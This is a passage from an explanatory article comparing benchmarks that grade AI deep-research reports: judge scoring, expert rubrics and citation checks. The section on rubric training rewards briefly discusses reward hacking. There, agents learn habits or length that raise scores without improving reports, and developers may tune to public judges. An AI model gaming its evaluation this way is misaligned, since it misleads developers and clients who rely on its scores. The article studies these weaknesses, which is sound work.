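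The annotators spent about an hour and a half on each set of four reports, or 22 minutes per report. Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes. In 22 minutes, an annotator can form a view of a report's structure and argument but has little time to check its sources.

The study also found a correlation of 0.995 between RACE's scores and the annotators' scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is less impressive than it looks because Du and colleagues calculated it from the average scores of only four agents, two of which were clearly better than the other two. The plain instruction to score the report did almost as well, at 0.989.

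Within single tasks, the correlation was only about 0.60, and even that figure excludes 13 of the 50 tasks because the annotators disagreed too much for their scores to be a useful standard. Errors on individual reports partly cancel out over many tasks, so RACE is much better for comparing agents across the whole benchmark than for judging whether the cargo-bike company's memo is good.

The benchmark's team used these human scores again in 2026 to choose a new judge, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also uses them as its standard for long research reports. The scores cover 200 reports, all in Chinese and all from agents of spring 2025. Nobody has used them to test whether a judge can distinguish between two of today's much stronger agents, or whether it judges English reports as well as Chinese ones.

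### The scores in 2025 and 2026

Du and colleagues' original judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. After Google announced that it would retire the model in June 2026, the team compared three possible replacements and chose OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which agreed with the annotators on 73.0% of pairs. The team reports on the *DeepResearch Bench* project page that the three candidates beat the human baseline by 1.3 to 3 points. Those margins compare an average of four measures with a human baseline for only one of them, pairwise agreement. On pairwise agreement alone, the candidates' lead is larger, at 2.2 to 4.2 points.

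The team also had the new judge score the original agents' results again:

| Agent (spring 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 49.98 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 47.84 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 43.05 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 41.22 |

The order stayed the same, but every score rose by about a point. That matters at the top of the leaderboard, where less than a point separated the first three entries on 14 September 2026. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* lists them as ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch with 55.99, cellcog-max with 55.78 and SPIA DeepResearch with 55.12. The benchmark's team therefore ranked scores from the two judges separately. An earlier version of the *DeepResearch Bench* page records Xiaoyi DeepResearch as the leader in April, with 57.00 under the old judge, but that higher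 score doesn't mean it was better than September's leader.

When the LongCat team tested the best-known products, ChatGPT's deep research scored 54.95, Claude's 53.43 and Gemini's 50.21, all below the 55.25 for the team's own system. These are not official entries, and the number of tasks with a score varied between systems. The highest score in any of these sources is 58.03, which Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported for their agent DuMate-DeepResearch. That is equivalent to about 1.38 times the reference report's marks.

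With its scores converted in the same way, OpenAI's agent went from about 8% below the reference in 2025 to 22% above it in 2026. This is probably real progress, but the references are another AI system's reports, not professionals' work, so a score above 50 doesn't mean that an agent has matched an analyst.

Some of the rise may also come from developers learning what the judge scores highly, since the tasks, criteria and scoring code are public. Yan and colleagues' agent writes quality criteria for each task and uses them to guide its work, much as RACE's judge writes criteria for grading. This may well improve the reports, but it could also raise their scores by more than the improvement warrants.

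### Gemini as author and judge

In the original version of the test, a Gemini model wrote the criteria and scored the reports, and Gemini Deep Research wrote the references and came first. Later scores give little evidence that the judge was biased toward reports from its own model family. With an OpenAI model as judge, Gemini's lead over OpenAI's agent grew slightly, from 1.9 points to 2.1.

Changing the judge did not remove the other possible source of bias, because the references are still the Gemini reports from April 2025. If the judge treats the reference as a model of a good report, an agent with a similar structure and emphasis could gain an advantage. Results from *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), a test from the same laboratory, are consistent with this bias. It has no reference reports of this kind and takes its criteria from articles by human experts. On that test, also with GPT-5.5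 as judge, OpenAI's agent scored 43.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scored 40.0, the reverse of their order under RACE.

The two tests measure different things, so the reversal could easily have another cause. A more direct check would be to rerun RACE with references from a different agent or from human experts. Du and colleagues tested RACE without a reference, but not with a different one.

### Scores without fact-checking

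No step in RACE checks whether a report is true. The judge has no search tool, and the cleaning step removes the citations before the judge reads the report. DeepResearch Bench separately checks whether cited pages support a report's claims, using a method called FACT, but the result doesn't affect the RACE score.

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how RACE scores outdated reports. The researchers chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, and produced several versions of each report. One version used information from December 2025, and another used only what an agent could have known in January 2025. RACE's average score for comprehensiveness was 50.02 for the current reports and 50.04 for the outdated ones, and its score for depth fell only marginally. The researchers were promoting a rival method and picked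 questions on which RACE was likely to do badly, but a reader asking about a current law would want outdated reports to score much lower.

The criteria have a similar weakness, because a language model writes them from memory. If the buyers' subsidy began after the model's training, the judge is unlikely to write a criterion about it, and a memo that leaves it out may lose no points. Ben Avraham and colleagues asked people to rate checklist questions about the key facts a report should contain. On a scale from 0 to 1, questions from a language model alone averaged 0.79, while those from an agent that could search the web averaged 0.92. Du and colleagues' laboratory has also moved away from machine-written criteria. *DeepResearch Bench II* warns in its abstract that criteria "directly defined by LLMs" can bias scores relative to human experts.

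RACE would probably also miss the cargo-bike memo's worst error, the wrong sales count. The judge might notice the error if the reference report gave the right count, but it would have to decide which count was right without being able to look anything up.

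## Grading a report against a list of expert criteria

In RACE, the judge writes the criteria. If an expert writes them instead, each criterion can contain the right answer. For the cargo-bike memo, one criterion might be "sizes the market with the count of 25,000 electric bikes". The judge then doesn't need to know the bicycle trade, because it only has to check which number the memo uses.

### How experts wrote and reviewed one set of rubrics

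*DRACO*, which Perplexity published in February 2026, has 100 tasks in ten fields, including finance, law, medicine and shopping. Perplexity started with 1,000 English queries from September and October 2025 whose answers had left its users unhappy. A language model removed personal details and made the queries longer and more precise. One began as a few keywords about the industrial automation market and what it meant for sales reps. The finished task covers Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025 and requires named Siemens and ABB contracts with their values. The added detail makes reports much easier to grade, but it also means the agent has less to work out about what the report should cover.

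Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the rubrics. For each task, one expert drafted the criteria with a language model's help, and a second expert proposed changes until both were satisfied. Perplexity then ran its own agent on the task. If the agent scored above 90%, Perplexity treated the rubric as too easy and sent it back to its author. About 45% of rubrics were sent back this way. An in-house expert and an AI specialist did a final check of the rubrics and returned about 10% of them.

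*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, sets out what such reviewers should look for. Each criterion must be correct, and most readers should agree on whether a response meets it. No two criteria may penalise the same mistake, and together they should cover everything in a perfect response. Independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This is reassuring about the criteria listed, but marking each one "agree" or "disagree" doesn't show which criteria are missing.

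*DRACO* has an average of 39.3 criteria per task, about half of them factual:

| Category | Criteria per task | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | −500 to +20 |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 8.6 | −100 to +10 |
| Presentation | 5.6 | −50 to +20 |
| Citation quality | 4.8 | −150 to +10 |

About one criterion in ten describes a fault and has a negative weight. Penalties outside medicine are typically between −10 and −25. A report loses at least 50 points for harmful medical guidance and can lose 500 for a dangerous recommendation.

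### Turning the marks into a score

Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. A fault counts as "met" when the report commits it. DRACO's main result is the normalised score, which divides the points earned by the most a report could earn and keeps the result between 0% and 100%:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i \max(0, w_i)}\right)\right)$$

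The pass rate ignores the size of the weights. It is the share of the $n$ criteria on which the report did the right thing, either by meeting a requirement or by avoiding a fault:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{100}{n}\left(\sum_{w_i > 0} m_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} (1 - m_i)\right)$$

Suppose the rubric for the market-entry memo has five criteria, and two agents each write a memo:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
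|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the current import duty | +10 | Met | Met |
| Compares the main competitors' prices | +10 | Met | Met |
| Mentions that the subsidy ends in the spring | +5 | Met | Unmet |
| Puts the recommendation on the first page | +5 | Met | Unmet |
| Sizes the market with a count that includes bikes without a motor | −25 | Met | Unmet |
| **Pass rate** | | 80% | 60% |
| **Normalised score** | | 16.7% | 66.7% |

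Memo A earns all 30 available points but loses 25 for the wrong count, so its normalised score is 5/30. Memo B covers less but makes no serious mistake, and scores 20/30. Memo A has the higher pass rate, but memo B has the higher normalised score and is the one a client could safely use. In Perplexity's results, both measures rank all seven systems in the same order, so heavy penalties evidently didn't decide the ranking.

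A task's score cannot fall below zero, which limits the effect of the largest penalties. A medical task has about 29 positive criteria. If they averaged 10 points each, a report could earn 290, and a single −500 error would reduce its score to zero. But that task is one of 100, so even the most dangerous recommendation lowers an agent's overall score by at most one point. Anyone choosing an agent for medical questions would learn more from a separate count of dangerous answers.

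### Perplexity's win on its own benchmark

Perplexity's agent came first in *DRACO*:

| System | Normalised score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research, using Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search and code | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 56.9% |
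| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search and code | 46.7% | 50.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 48.0% |

Two of the selection steps worked against Perplexity, which is some reassurance given that it won its own test. The tasks came from queries on which its product had disappointed people. The 90% rule then made tasks harder if Perplexity's agent did well on them, but not if a rival did. Suppose Perplexity scores 95% on one task and 60% on another, while a rival scores 60% and 95%. The rule sends back the rubric for the first task and keeps the one for the second, on which Perplexity is 35 points behind.

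Other choices may have helped Perplexity. The requests are spread across fields in the same proportions as those of Perplexity's users. The rewriting added the kind of context that goes with successful results in Perplexity's usage data. Perplexity also wrote the instructions for the two plain Claude models. The OpenAI agents dated from June 2025, while Perplexity's best version used a 2026 model. A fairer comparison is between Perplexity's agent and Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary tools, because both use the same model. Perplexity's agent scored 10.7 points higher, which suggests that its harness helps, at least on requests like these.

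Perplexity's researchers also report that it led in all ten fields, but only if you count the better of its two versions in each. On tasks that require finding an obscure fact, the top-ranked version scored 58.1%, behind Gemini (62.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (66.2%). Perplexity came first with each of three judges, although its score ranged from 50.4% to 75.5% depending on the judge. These figures don't measure how well it handles ordinary requests, because Perplexity deliberately left out the easy ones.

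### Writing criteria from scratch

People who edit a language model's draft of a rubric may accept its choice of what to grade. To avoid this, *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people write all 2,593 criteria for its 101 tasks without a model's help. One person wrote each task and its rubric, a second reviewed them until both agreed, and a third made the final changes. The paper calls these people experts, meaning that they have a strong science or engineering background and are skilled at designing tasks. They chose subjects they knew but weren't necessarily specialists, so a rubric on business planning may not be what a consultant would write.

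Weights run from −5 to +5, and criteria weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory. The judge can also mark a criterion as partially met, which makes $m_i$ equal to 0.5 in

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

One task is to assess whether social media has done society more good than harm. Three of its criteria are covering at least five areas of society (+5), discussing regulation (+3) and making sweeping claims without citations (−4). Suppose a report covers five areas, ignores regulation and partly meets the third criterion. With half credit for partly met criteria, it scores (5 − 2)/8, or 37.5%, on these three criteria. When the only grades are "met" and "unmet", Sharma and colleagues count partly met criteria as unmet, so the report loses no points for its sweeping claims and scores 62.5%.

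The stricter marking lowered the average scores because most criteria are positive, but it didn't change the agents' ranking. Gemini's agent went from 67.7% to 61.5%, OpenAI's from 66.4% to 59.7%, and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%.

The judges matched human graders much better without partial credit. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, which is 1 when a judge assigns every grade exactly as people do. The score was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was added as a third. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating agents any better. Some of the drop is expected, since three grades give graders more ways to disagree.

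The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples raised two-grade agreement by one to three points. When a language model expanded the criteria with qualifications and examples, agreement on Gemini's reports fell from 0.76 to 0.56. This supports the decision to keep human wording, but the comparison covers only one way of using a model, and a lighter edit might reduce agreement less.

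Agents had the most trouble with requirements that the request didn't state, such as covering subsidies in the cargo-bike memo. In tasks with such requirements, missing them accounted for 45% to 49% of the failures. Newer agents score higher. In September 2026, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reported scores of 79.8% for the team's own system, 74.2% for ChatGPT's deep research, 72.9% for Claude's and 64.9% for Gemini's.

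### Taking criteria from published expert work

Another approach is to start from something an expert has already written. *DeepResearch Bench II* uses 132 openly licensed review articles that address the same questions as the original DeepResearch Bench and whose findings an agent could reach from public sources. A language model turned each article into a task and a list of criteria, with an average of about 71 criteria per article. *DeepResearch Bench II* then checked the criteria by grading each article against its own list. If an article met fewer than 90% of its criteria on facts or analysis, the model had probably invented some and had to start again. Annotators and field experts then revised the results.

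Each criterion states a specific finding that the report should contain. For example, one criterion is met only if the report attributes the loss of labor in small cities to a mismatch in the kinds of jobs available. Any plausible explanation, even a false one, would meet a vaguer criterion such as "Gave reasons for labor loss". All criteria have equal weight, and the score is the share that a report meets.

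On *DeepResearch Bench II*, OpenAI's agent scored highest in late 2025, at 45.4%. It met 89% of the criteria on presentation but only 40% of those on finding information. Mercor, which supplies experts for AI training and testing, runs 130 of the benchmark's tasks and lists a top score of 56.1%. Agents may not consult the source article, and the LongCat report describes a penalty under which a criterion scores −1 if the supporting sentence cites that article.

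The benchmark's team describes the low scores as a substantial gap between agents and human experts. But the source article is a very demanding standard, because the criteria come from it and it therefore meets nearly all of them. A second expert writing independently on the same question would probably miss many of the first expert's points.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this from finance in *RubricAtlas*. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate and create value. Within each type, they used language models to identify the questions that analysts asked repeatedly across companies. A typical report addressed 54% of its type's questions. Three reports together covered 79% on average, and ten covered 96%.

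The questions form a shared rubric for each type, with 8,160 yes-or-no checks in all. One asks which capabilities give an oil and gas producer an advantage over its peers, and whether the advantage can last. A full answer needs three results, which are the capabilities with figures, a comparison with named competitors, and the conditions that would sustain or erode the advantage. If $p_{qj}$ is the share of checks passed for required result $j$ of question $q$, the report's score is

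$$T = 100 \times \frac{\sum_q v_q T_q}{\sum_q v_q}, \qquad T_q = \frac{1}{J_q}\sum_{j=1}^{J_q} p_{qj}$$

where $J_q$ is the number of required results and $v_q$ is the question's weight. An unacceptable substitute sets $p_{qj}$ to 0. Suppose a report passes every check on capabilities, compares the company only with an industry average, and passes two of three checks on lasting advantage. It gets (1 + 0 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56, for the question. This structure stops a long list of small checks from giving one question more influence.

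Wang and colleagues give a weight of 20 to questions that appear in at most half of the source reports and 10 to more common ones. They wanted to reward depth, but the weighting is debatable. Of the ten agents they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 59.5, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 57.5, but GLM-5.3 came first when they scored only the common questions.

They also tested what happens when a rubric depends on one expert's report. When they rescored the agents using only the questions covered by the report behind each task, the average rose by 10.5 points. Kendall's tau between the new ranking and the original was 0.60 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones), so about nine of the 45 pairs among the ten agents changed order. With random sets of the same number of questions, about four pairs changed order, so having fewer questions explains some of the change. Much of the rest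 probably reflects the source author's interests, which is a reason to be cautious about any rubric taken from a single article.

### Taking criteria from Wikipedia

DRBench Pro, the coverage test by Huang and colleagues, automatically generates far longer lists of criteria. It starts with 48 Wikipedia articles and follows their links up to three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 chose which links to keep, grouped them into 144 research tasks and wrote a general request for each task. The agent sees only that request. Each remaining link became a criterion that asks whether the report covers how the two linked subjects are related. This produced 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per task.

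Breadth measures coverage across ten main branches of the topic, each with equal weight. Depth gives more credit to reports that follow a chain of related facts without gaps. The overall score for a task is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, $\sqrt{B \times D}$, so a report with 80% breadth and 20% depth gets 40%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score of 16 agents, 57.04%, with 53.09% breadth and 61.91% depth. Grok 4.5 was second, with 50.98%.

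Three experts rated 72 of the reports. Their overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the benchmark's scores, compared with 0.60 for a plain count of criteria met. Readers therefore seem to care how the facts in a report fit together, which a simple checklist doesn't measure.

The benchmark may slightly favour Claude, because a Claude model decided which knowledge to include. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten tasks with the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, Claude stayed first, but its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. A bigger limitation for professional work is that a Wikipedia link between two subjects doesn't show that a client needs to know about the connection. The cargo-bike company needs import duties and dealers' prices, which an encyclopedia is unlikely to contain.

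The highest scores on these benchmarks are not comparable, because the criteria and judges differ:

| Benchmark | Source of criteria | Tasks | Criteria per task | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DRACO* | Experts with a language model's help | 100 | 39 | 70.5% |
| ResearchRubrics | People writing from scratch | 101 | 26 | 79.8% |
| *DeepResearch Bench II* | One expert article per task | 132 | 71 | 56.1% |
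| RubricAtlas | Questions that recur across expert reports | 99 | 82 | 59.5% |
| DRBench Pro | Links between Wikipedia articles | 144 | 306 | 57.0% |

### What a list can miss

Suppose the memo advises the cargo-bike company to avoid most of the entry cost by leasing bikes through a local delivery firm instead of opening its own sales operation. This could be the best advice in the report, but it earns no points if the rubric's author expected a plain yes or no.

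Perplexity's researchers limited this problem by keeping only tasks on which several experts would agree about what makes a good answer. This makes the grading fairer but excludes requests where an original answer would be most valuable. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work tasks, makes criteria about specific examples optional unless the request calls for them, so an agent can choose different examples without failing a core requirement. *DeepResearch Bench II* instead requires particular findings, so it catches more false claims but also fails a well-supported explanation that differs from the article's.

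Lists also reflect importance poorly, especially when every criterion counts equally. Weights help, but many small facts can still outweigh one large error. If a rubric has 20 facts worth 5 points each and a sound recommendation worth 20, a memo with every fact right and the wrong recommendation scores 83%. Counting how often experts raise a question measures recurrence, not importance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

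The mandatory criteria in ResearchRubrics come closer to an acceptance threshold, but a report can still make up for failing one by meeting several optional criteria. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or just a lack of polish. The share of reports that meet every mandatory criterion would be more useful to a client.

It is hardest to write criteria for whether the whole argument holds. A memo could give the right duty, the right sales count and a fair comparison of competitors, yet recommend entry when its own figures show that revenue won't cover the cost. A criterion can catch this only if its author foresaw the mistake. Wang and colleagues tried ten general rules about faulty evidence, calculations and reasoning. Two judges applying these rules to the same reports had a median Cohen's kappa of only 0.16, compared with 0.71 when judging whether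 the required analysis was present. The researchers therefore left validity out of the RubricAtlas score, so a report can score well despite false facts and bad reasoning.

### When rubrics become training rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train agents. The agent writes several reports on the same request, a judge scores each one against a rubric, and the training makes the agent more likely to write reports like those that scored well. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, OpenAI trained its original deep research agent partly on open-ended tasks graded this way.

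Training needs thousands of rubrics, far more than experts can write by hand. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, argue that a language model given only a request will miss things, because the request doesn't reveal what evidence exists. They reverse the order. Their system explores a topic, collects documents on increasingly specific questions, and then writes a request and a rubric from the same material. It produced 9,064 pairs, which they used to train a small agent with the reward

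$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{citations}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

The agent performed about as well as DR Tulu, an earlier open agent of the same size, but used roughly a thirteenth of the computing time for this stage of training. Better rubrics evidently make the training more efficient.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, instead trained a model to write rubrics using experts' choices between reports. At least three experts compared two reports for each of more than 5,000 requests, and the researchers rewarded the model when its rubric gave the preferred report the higher score. They warn that noisy or incomplete rubrics can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

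Rubric writers tend to ask for similar things, such as named examples, a relevant regulation or a paragraph on risks. An agent can learn to include them all by habit, even if its developers never train it on the benchmark's own criteria. Clients benefit from some of these habits, but a high benchmark score becomes weaker evidence of qualities that the lists don't measure, such as a sense of priorities or a sound overall argument.

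LongCat's results are consistent with this effect but don't prove it. The team's training data included rubrics with unstated requirements and penalties, modeled on ResearchRubrics, and some of its tasks came from review articles, as in DeepResearch Bench II. With the harness unchanged, the team's new model improved most over the old one on ResearchRubrics, whose style the training data had imitated. It gained 7.9 points there, 2.7 on DeepResearch Bench II and 1.7 on DeepResearch Bench. However, the benchmarks use different scales, so these gains are hard to compare. The team also did not isolate the effect of the training data, so the new model may just be better at research.

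An agent could also learn to exploit length. Wang and colleagues found that a report twice as long as another on the same task scored about 6 points higher with one judge and 4 with the other. Adding irrelevant or repeated text brought no detectable gain, but they did not test relevant-sounding filler, which an agent trained this way would be more likely to produce.

A direct test would be to ask experts whether they prefer the reports an agent writes after rubric training to those it wrote before. Lv and colleagues checked their rubrics against human preferences but measured the trained agents on DeepResearch Bench, where a language model scores the reports.

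## Checking whether the sources support the claims

The cargo-bike company has no expert rubric with the right import duty to check its memo against, so its quickest check is to open the links and see whether the pages agree with the text. Du and colleagues automated this check for DeepResearch Bench with FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness).

### How FACT counts supported claims

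In FACT, a language model first lists each statement in a report with the web address cited for it. If the memo gives the sales count on page 1 and again on page 3, both times with a link to the trade association, the model keeps only one entry, so repeating a fact doesn't raise the score. Software then fetches the text of each page, and the model labels the statement either "support" or "not support", depending on whether the text gives enough evidence for it.

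For task $t$, let $N_t$ be the number of distinct pairs of statement and link, and let $S_t$ be the number with a verdict of "support". Over $T$ tasks, the two results are

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{S_t}{N_t}, \qquad \text{supported citations per report} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t$$

A report that cites nothing gets an accuracy of 0. Because accuracy is an average over reports, a short report counts as much as a long one. If the sources support both cited claims in one report and 50 of 100 in another, the accuracy is 75%, although the sources support only 51% of all the cited claims.

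The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a sample of 100 claim-source pairs, it agreed with people on 96% of the pairs they considered supported and 92% of the pairs they considered unsupported. With these error rates, an agent with a true accuracy of 90% would score about 87%.

In 2025, the two measures put the agents in quite different orders. The last column is an estimate from the other two:

| Agent (spring 2025) | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
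|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.24% | 31.26 | About 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.59% | 8.15 | About 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.44% | 111.21 | About 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.96% | 40.79 | About 12 |

Gemini's reports averaged 80 more supported citations than Perplexity's, but also about 22 more unsupported ones. An analyst who plans to check every link might prefer to start from Gemini's report, while a manager who will act on a report without checking it is probably safer with Perplexity's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model with web search, had a higher citation accuracy (94.04%) than any of the four agents, but it averaged fewer than ten supported citations.

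### Citation accuracy in 2026

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit of newer models, though not the strongest ones on sale in December 2026. They gave 14 models web search, asked them for cited reports and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. A claim failed the last check if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain.

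| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

A reader who only clicks on a few links and skims the pages would think these reports are much better than they are. The newer model also did worse than its predecessor in both the Claude Opus and GPT-5 families. The paper describes 130 queries, but every success rate it reports is a multiple of 1/30, so each model probably answered about 30. The smaller differences between models are therefore uncertain.

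These figures don't show that citations have become worse since 2025, because the audit's rules are stricter than FACT's. If a passage ends with a link, the software applies that link to all the preceding sentences without one. The linked page then has to support all of them, even if the agent meant the link only for the last sentence. The audit also ran plain models in the researchers' own harness instead of the companies' deep-research products.

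Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits. When the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of cited claims that had support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links kept working and the pages stayed relevant, so the researchers blame information overload. That is plausible, but agents with more material may also write more sentences that combine several sources, and such sentences can fail a check against any single page. The high starting figures also probably come from few citations, since an agent can't cite many pages after two tool calls. Still, the fall is large enough that a long list of sources isn't good evidence that a report is reliable.

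### A misleading memo with perfect citation accuracy

Suppose the agent writes a memo with these eight claims:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Shops sold 40,000 cargo bikes last year. | Trade association |
| The average price is €5,000. | Retail price survey |
| Buyers receive a subsidy of €1,000. | Government page |
| Demand will double within three years. | Blog of a bike-leasing firm |
| Sales have grown by a third in two years. | No link, but the association's page has the figure |
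| The company can earn €20 million a year. | The memo's own calculation |
| Import duty is too low to matter. | None |
| The company should enter the market. | The memo's own conclusion |

FACT extracts the memo's four linked claims, finds support for each and scores the memo 100%. But the memo relies on a count that includes bikes without a motor and omits the statistics office's lower count, which would reverse the recommendation. The subsidy ends in the spring, according to a passage further down the government page. The forecast comes from a firm that profits from optimism about cargo bikes. The duty also rose last year.

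Removing links can even improve the score. The agent cited nothing for the duty claim and its accuracy was 100%, but it would have fallen to 80% if the agent had linked that claim to a page that didn't support it.

### Tracing uncited claims and rating sources

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, try to check claims across the whole report. DEER is a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks that experts adapted from questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A language model extracts every claim and decides whether it has its own citation, relies on an earlier citation, needs no citation, or needs one but has no identifiable source. The model groups restatements in introductions and conclusions separately.

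For a claim without a link, the model looks for earlier sentences that it depends on and borrows their citations. If $C(s_i)$ is the set of citations in sentence $s_i$, and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences that it relies on, the grader checks the claim against

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

In the memo, this tracing connects the growth figure to the association's page. In a test on 131 such claims, about 71% of the citations it recovered were correct, and it recovered about 74% of the citations it should have found.

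DEER then calculates the memo's evidence coverage, which is 62.5% because five of its eight claims have a traceable source. All five have support, so the memo scores 100% on what Han and colleagues call claim factuality. DEER also measures the share of sources that are reliable. It counts official statistics and authoritative institutions as reliable, and personal blogs and unverified forums as unreliable. A company's marketing blog would presumably count as unreliable, which leaves three reliable sources out of four, or 75%. Another measure rewards reports that spread their citations evenly over many pages, but four pages that repeat one press release would score as high as four independent studies.

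These results show the weak forecast and the gap in sourcing, but not the wrong sales count. DEER also doesn't search for evidence about the import duty. An unsourced claim only lowers coverage, and by the same amount whether it is true or false. The revenue calculation and the recommendation lower coverage too, because the ratio includes every claim. A memo with more original analysis can therefore score worse on this measure.

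Han and colleagues tested five deep-research systems. OpenAI's scored highest for information integrity, at 7.14 out of 10. The five scored between 4.64 and 5.37 for analytical soundness, while GPT-5 without web search scored 6.18, but only 2.11 for integrity. Good sourcing and good reasoning evidently don't always go together, and Han and colleagues suggest that a large amount of outside material can make a report's argument less clear.

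The support scores are probably too low. The researchers tested their judge on 87 claims, 82 of which human experts considered supported, and it was right about 77% of the time. A judge that approved every claim would have been right 94% of the time. Since only five claims lacked support, most of the judge's 20 errors must have been rejections of supported claims. Its accuracy rose to 88.5% when the researchers added claims with altered numbers or reversed meanings.

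### Separate tests for missing and wrong citations

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, treat a missing citation and a wrong one as different faults. Their benchmark has 100 tasks, including market analyses much like the cargo-bike memo, and many need information that is current on the day of the test. Its scoring suite, DeepEval, measures six qualities. Four of them bear on whether a reader can rely on the report's claims and reasoning:

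| Test | What the judge does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation association | Lists claims with no source or an obviously mismatched one | 100 for no problems, 90 for one or two, down to 10 for 18 or more |
| Citation accuracy | Opens the links and checks the claims that cite them | Number of dead links, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims |
| Consistency | Lists contradictions within the report | Same scale as association |
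| Depth | Compares the report with one from an open-source agent, Open Deep Research | Share of comparisons won, leaving out ties |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 judge association, consistency and depth, while an agent with web access checks citation accuracy. For depth, a judge scores both reports out of 5 on each of five qualities, such as causal reasoning and criticism of assumptions. It then scores the reports again with their order reversed. A difference of one point or less counts as a tie.

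The results for 17 systems from 2025 show why the separation is useful. OpenAI's o3 agent covered 85.0% of the points on the tasks' checklists but scored only 30.9 for citation association, the lowest of all. Open Deep Research scored 77.2 for association, second only to Deerflow+, an open-source system that the benchmark's team had improved. Yet on market analyses, Open Deep Research had the most citation errors of the three systems whose accuracy Wang and colleagues tested:

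| System | Total errors per report | Unsupported claims | Irrelevant pages | Dead links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 65.0 | 43.8 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Grok-4 Deep Research | 74.2 | 61.5 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Open Deep Research | 91.9 | 68.4 | 11.6 | 11.9 |

It attached sources to most of its claims, but many of those sources didn't support the claims. The table gives counts rather than rates, so a system that cites more has more chances to fail, and the table can't show which system had the highest citation accuracy. The association score has a similar problem, because a report with 14 uncited claims scores 30 whether it makes 20 claims or 200.

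Consistency scores ranged from 57.4 for Grok-4 Deep Research to 76.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary web search. Only Deerflow+ and Gemini Deep Research won more than half of their comparisons with Open Deep Research on depth. Wang and colleagues conclude that most systems are better at collecting information than at analyzing it.

The association test would probably catch the memo's claim about import duty. The memo would pass the consistency test because it mentions only one sales count. A memo that included both counts without explaining them might lose points for the contradiction, even though the client would be more likely to notice the problem. To catch the missing count, a grader needs a criterion that requires it or must do its own research.

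### Dead, blocked and changed pages

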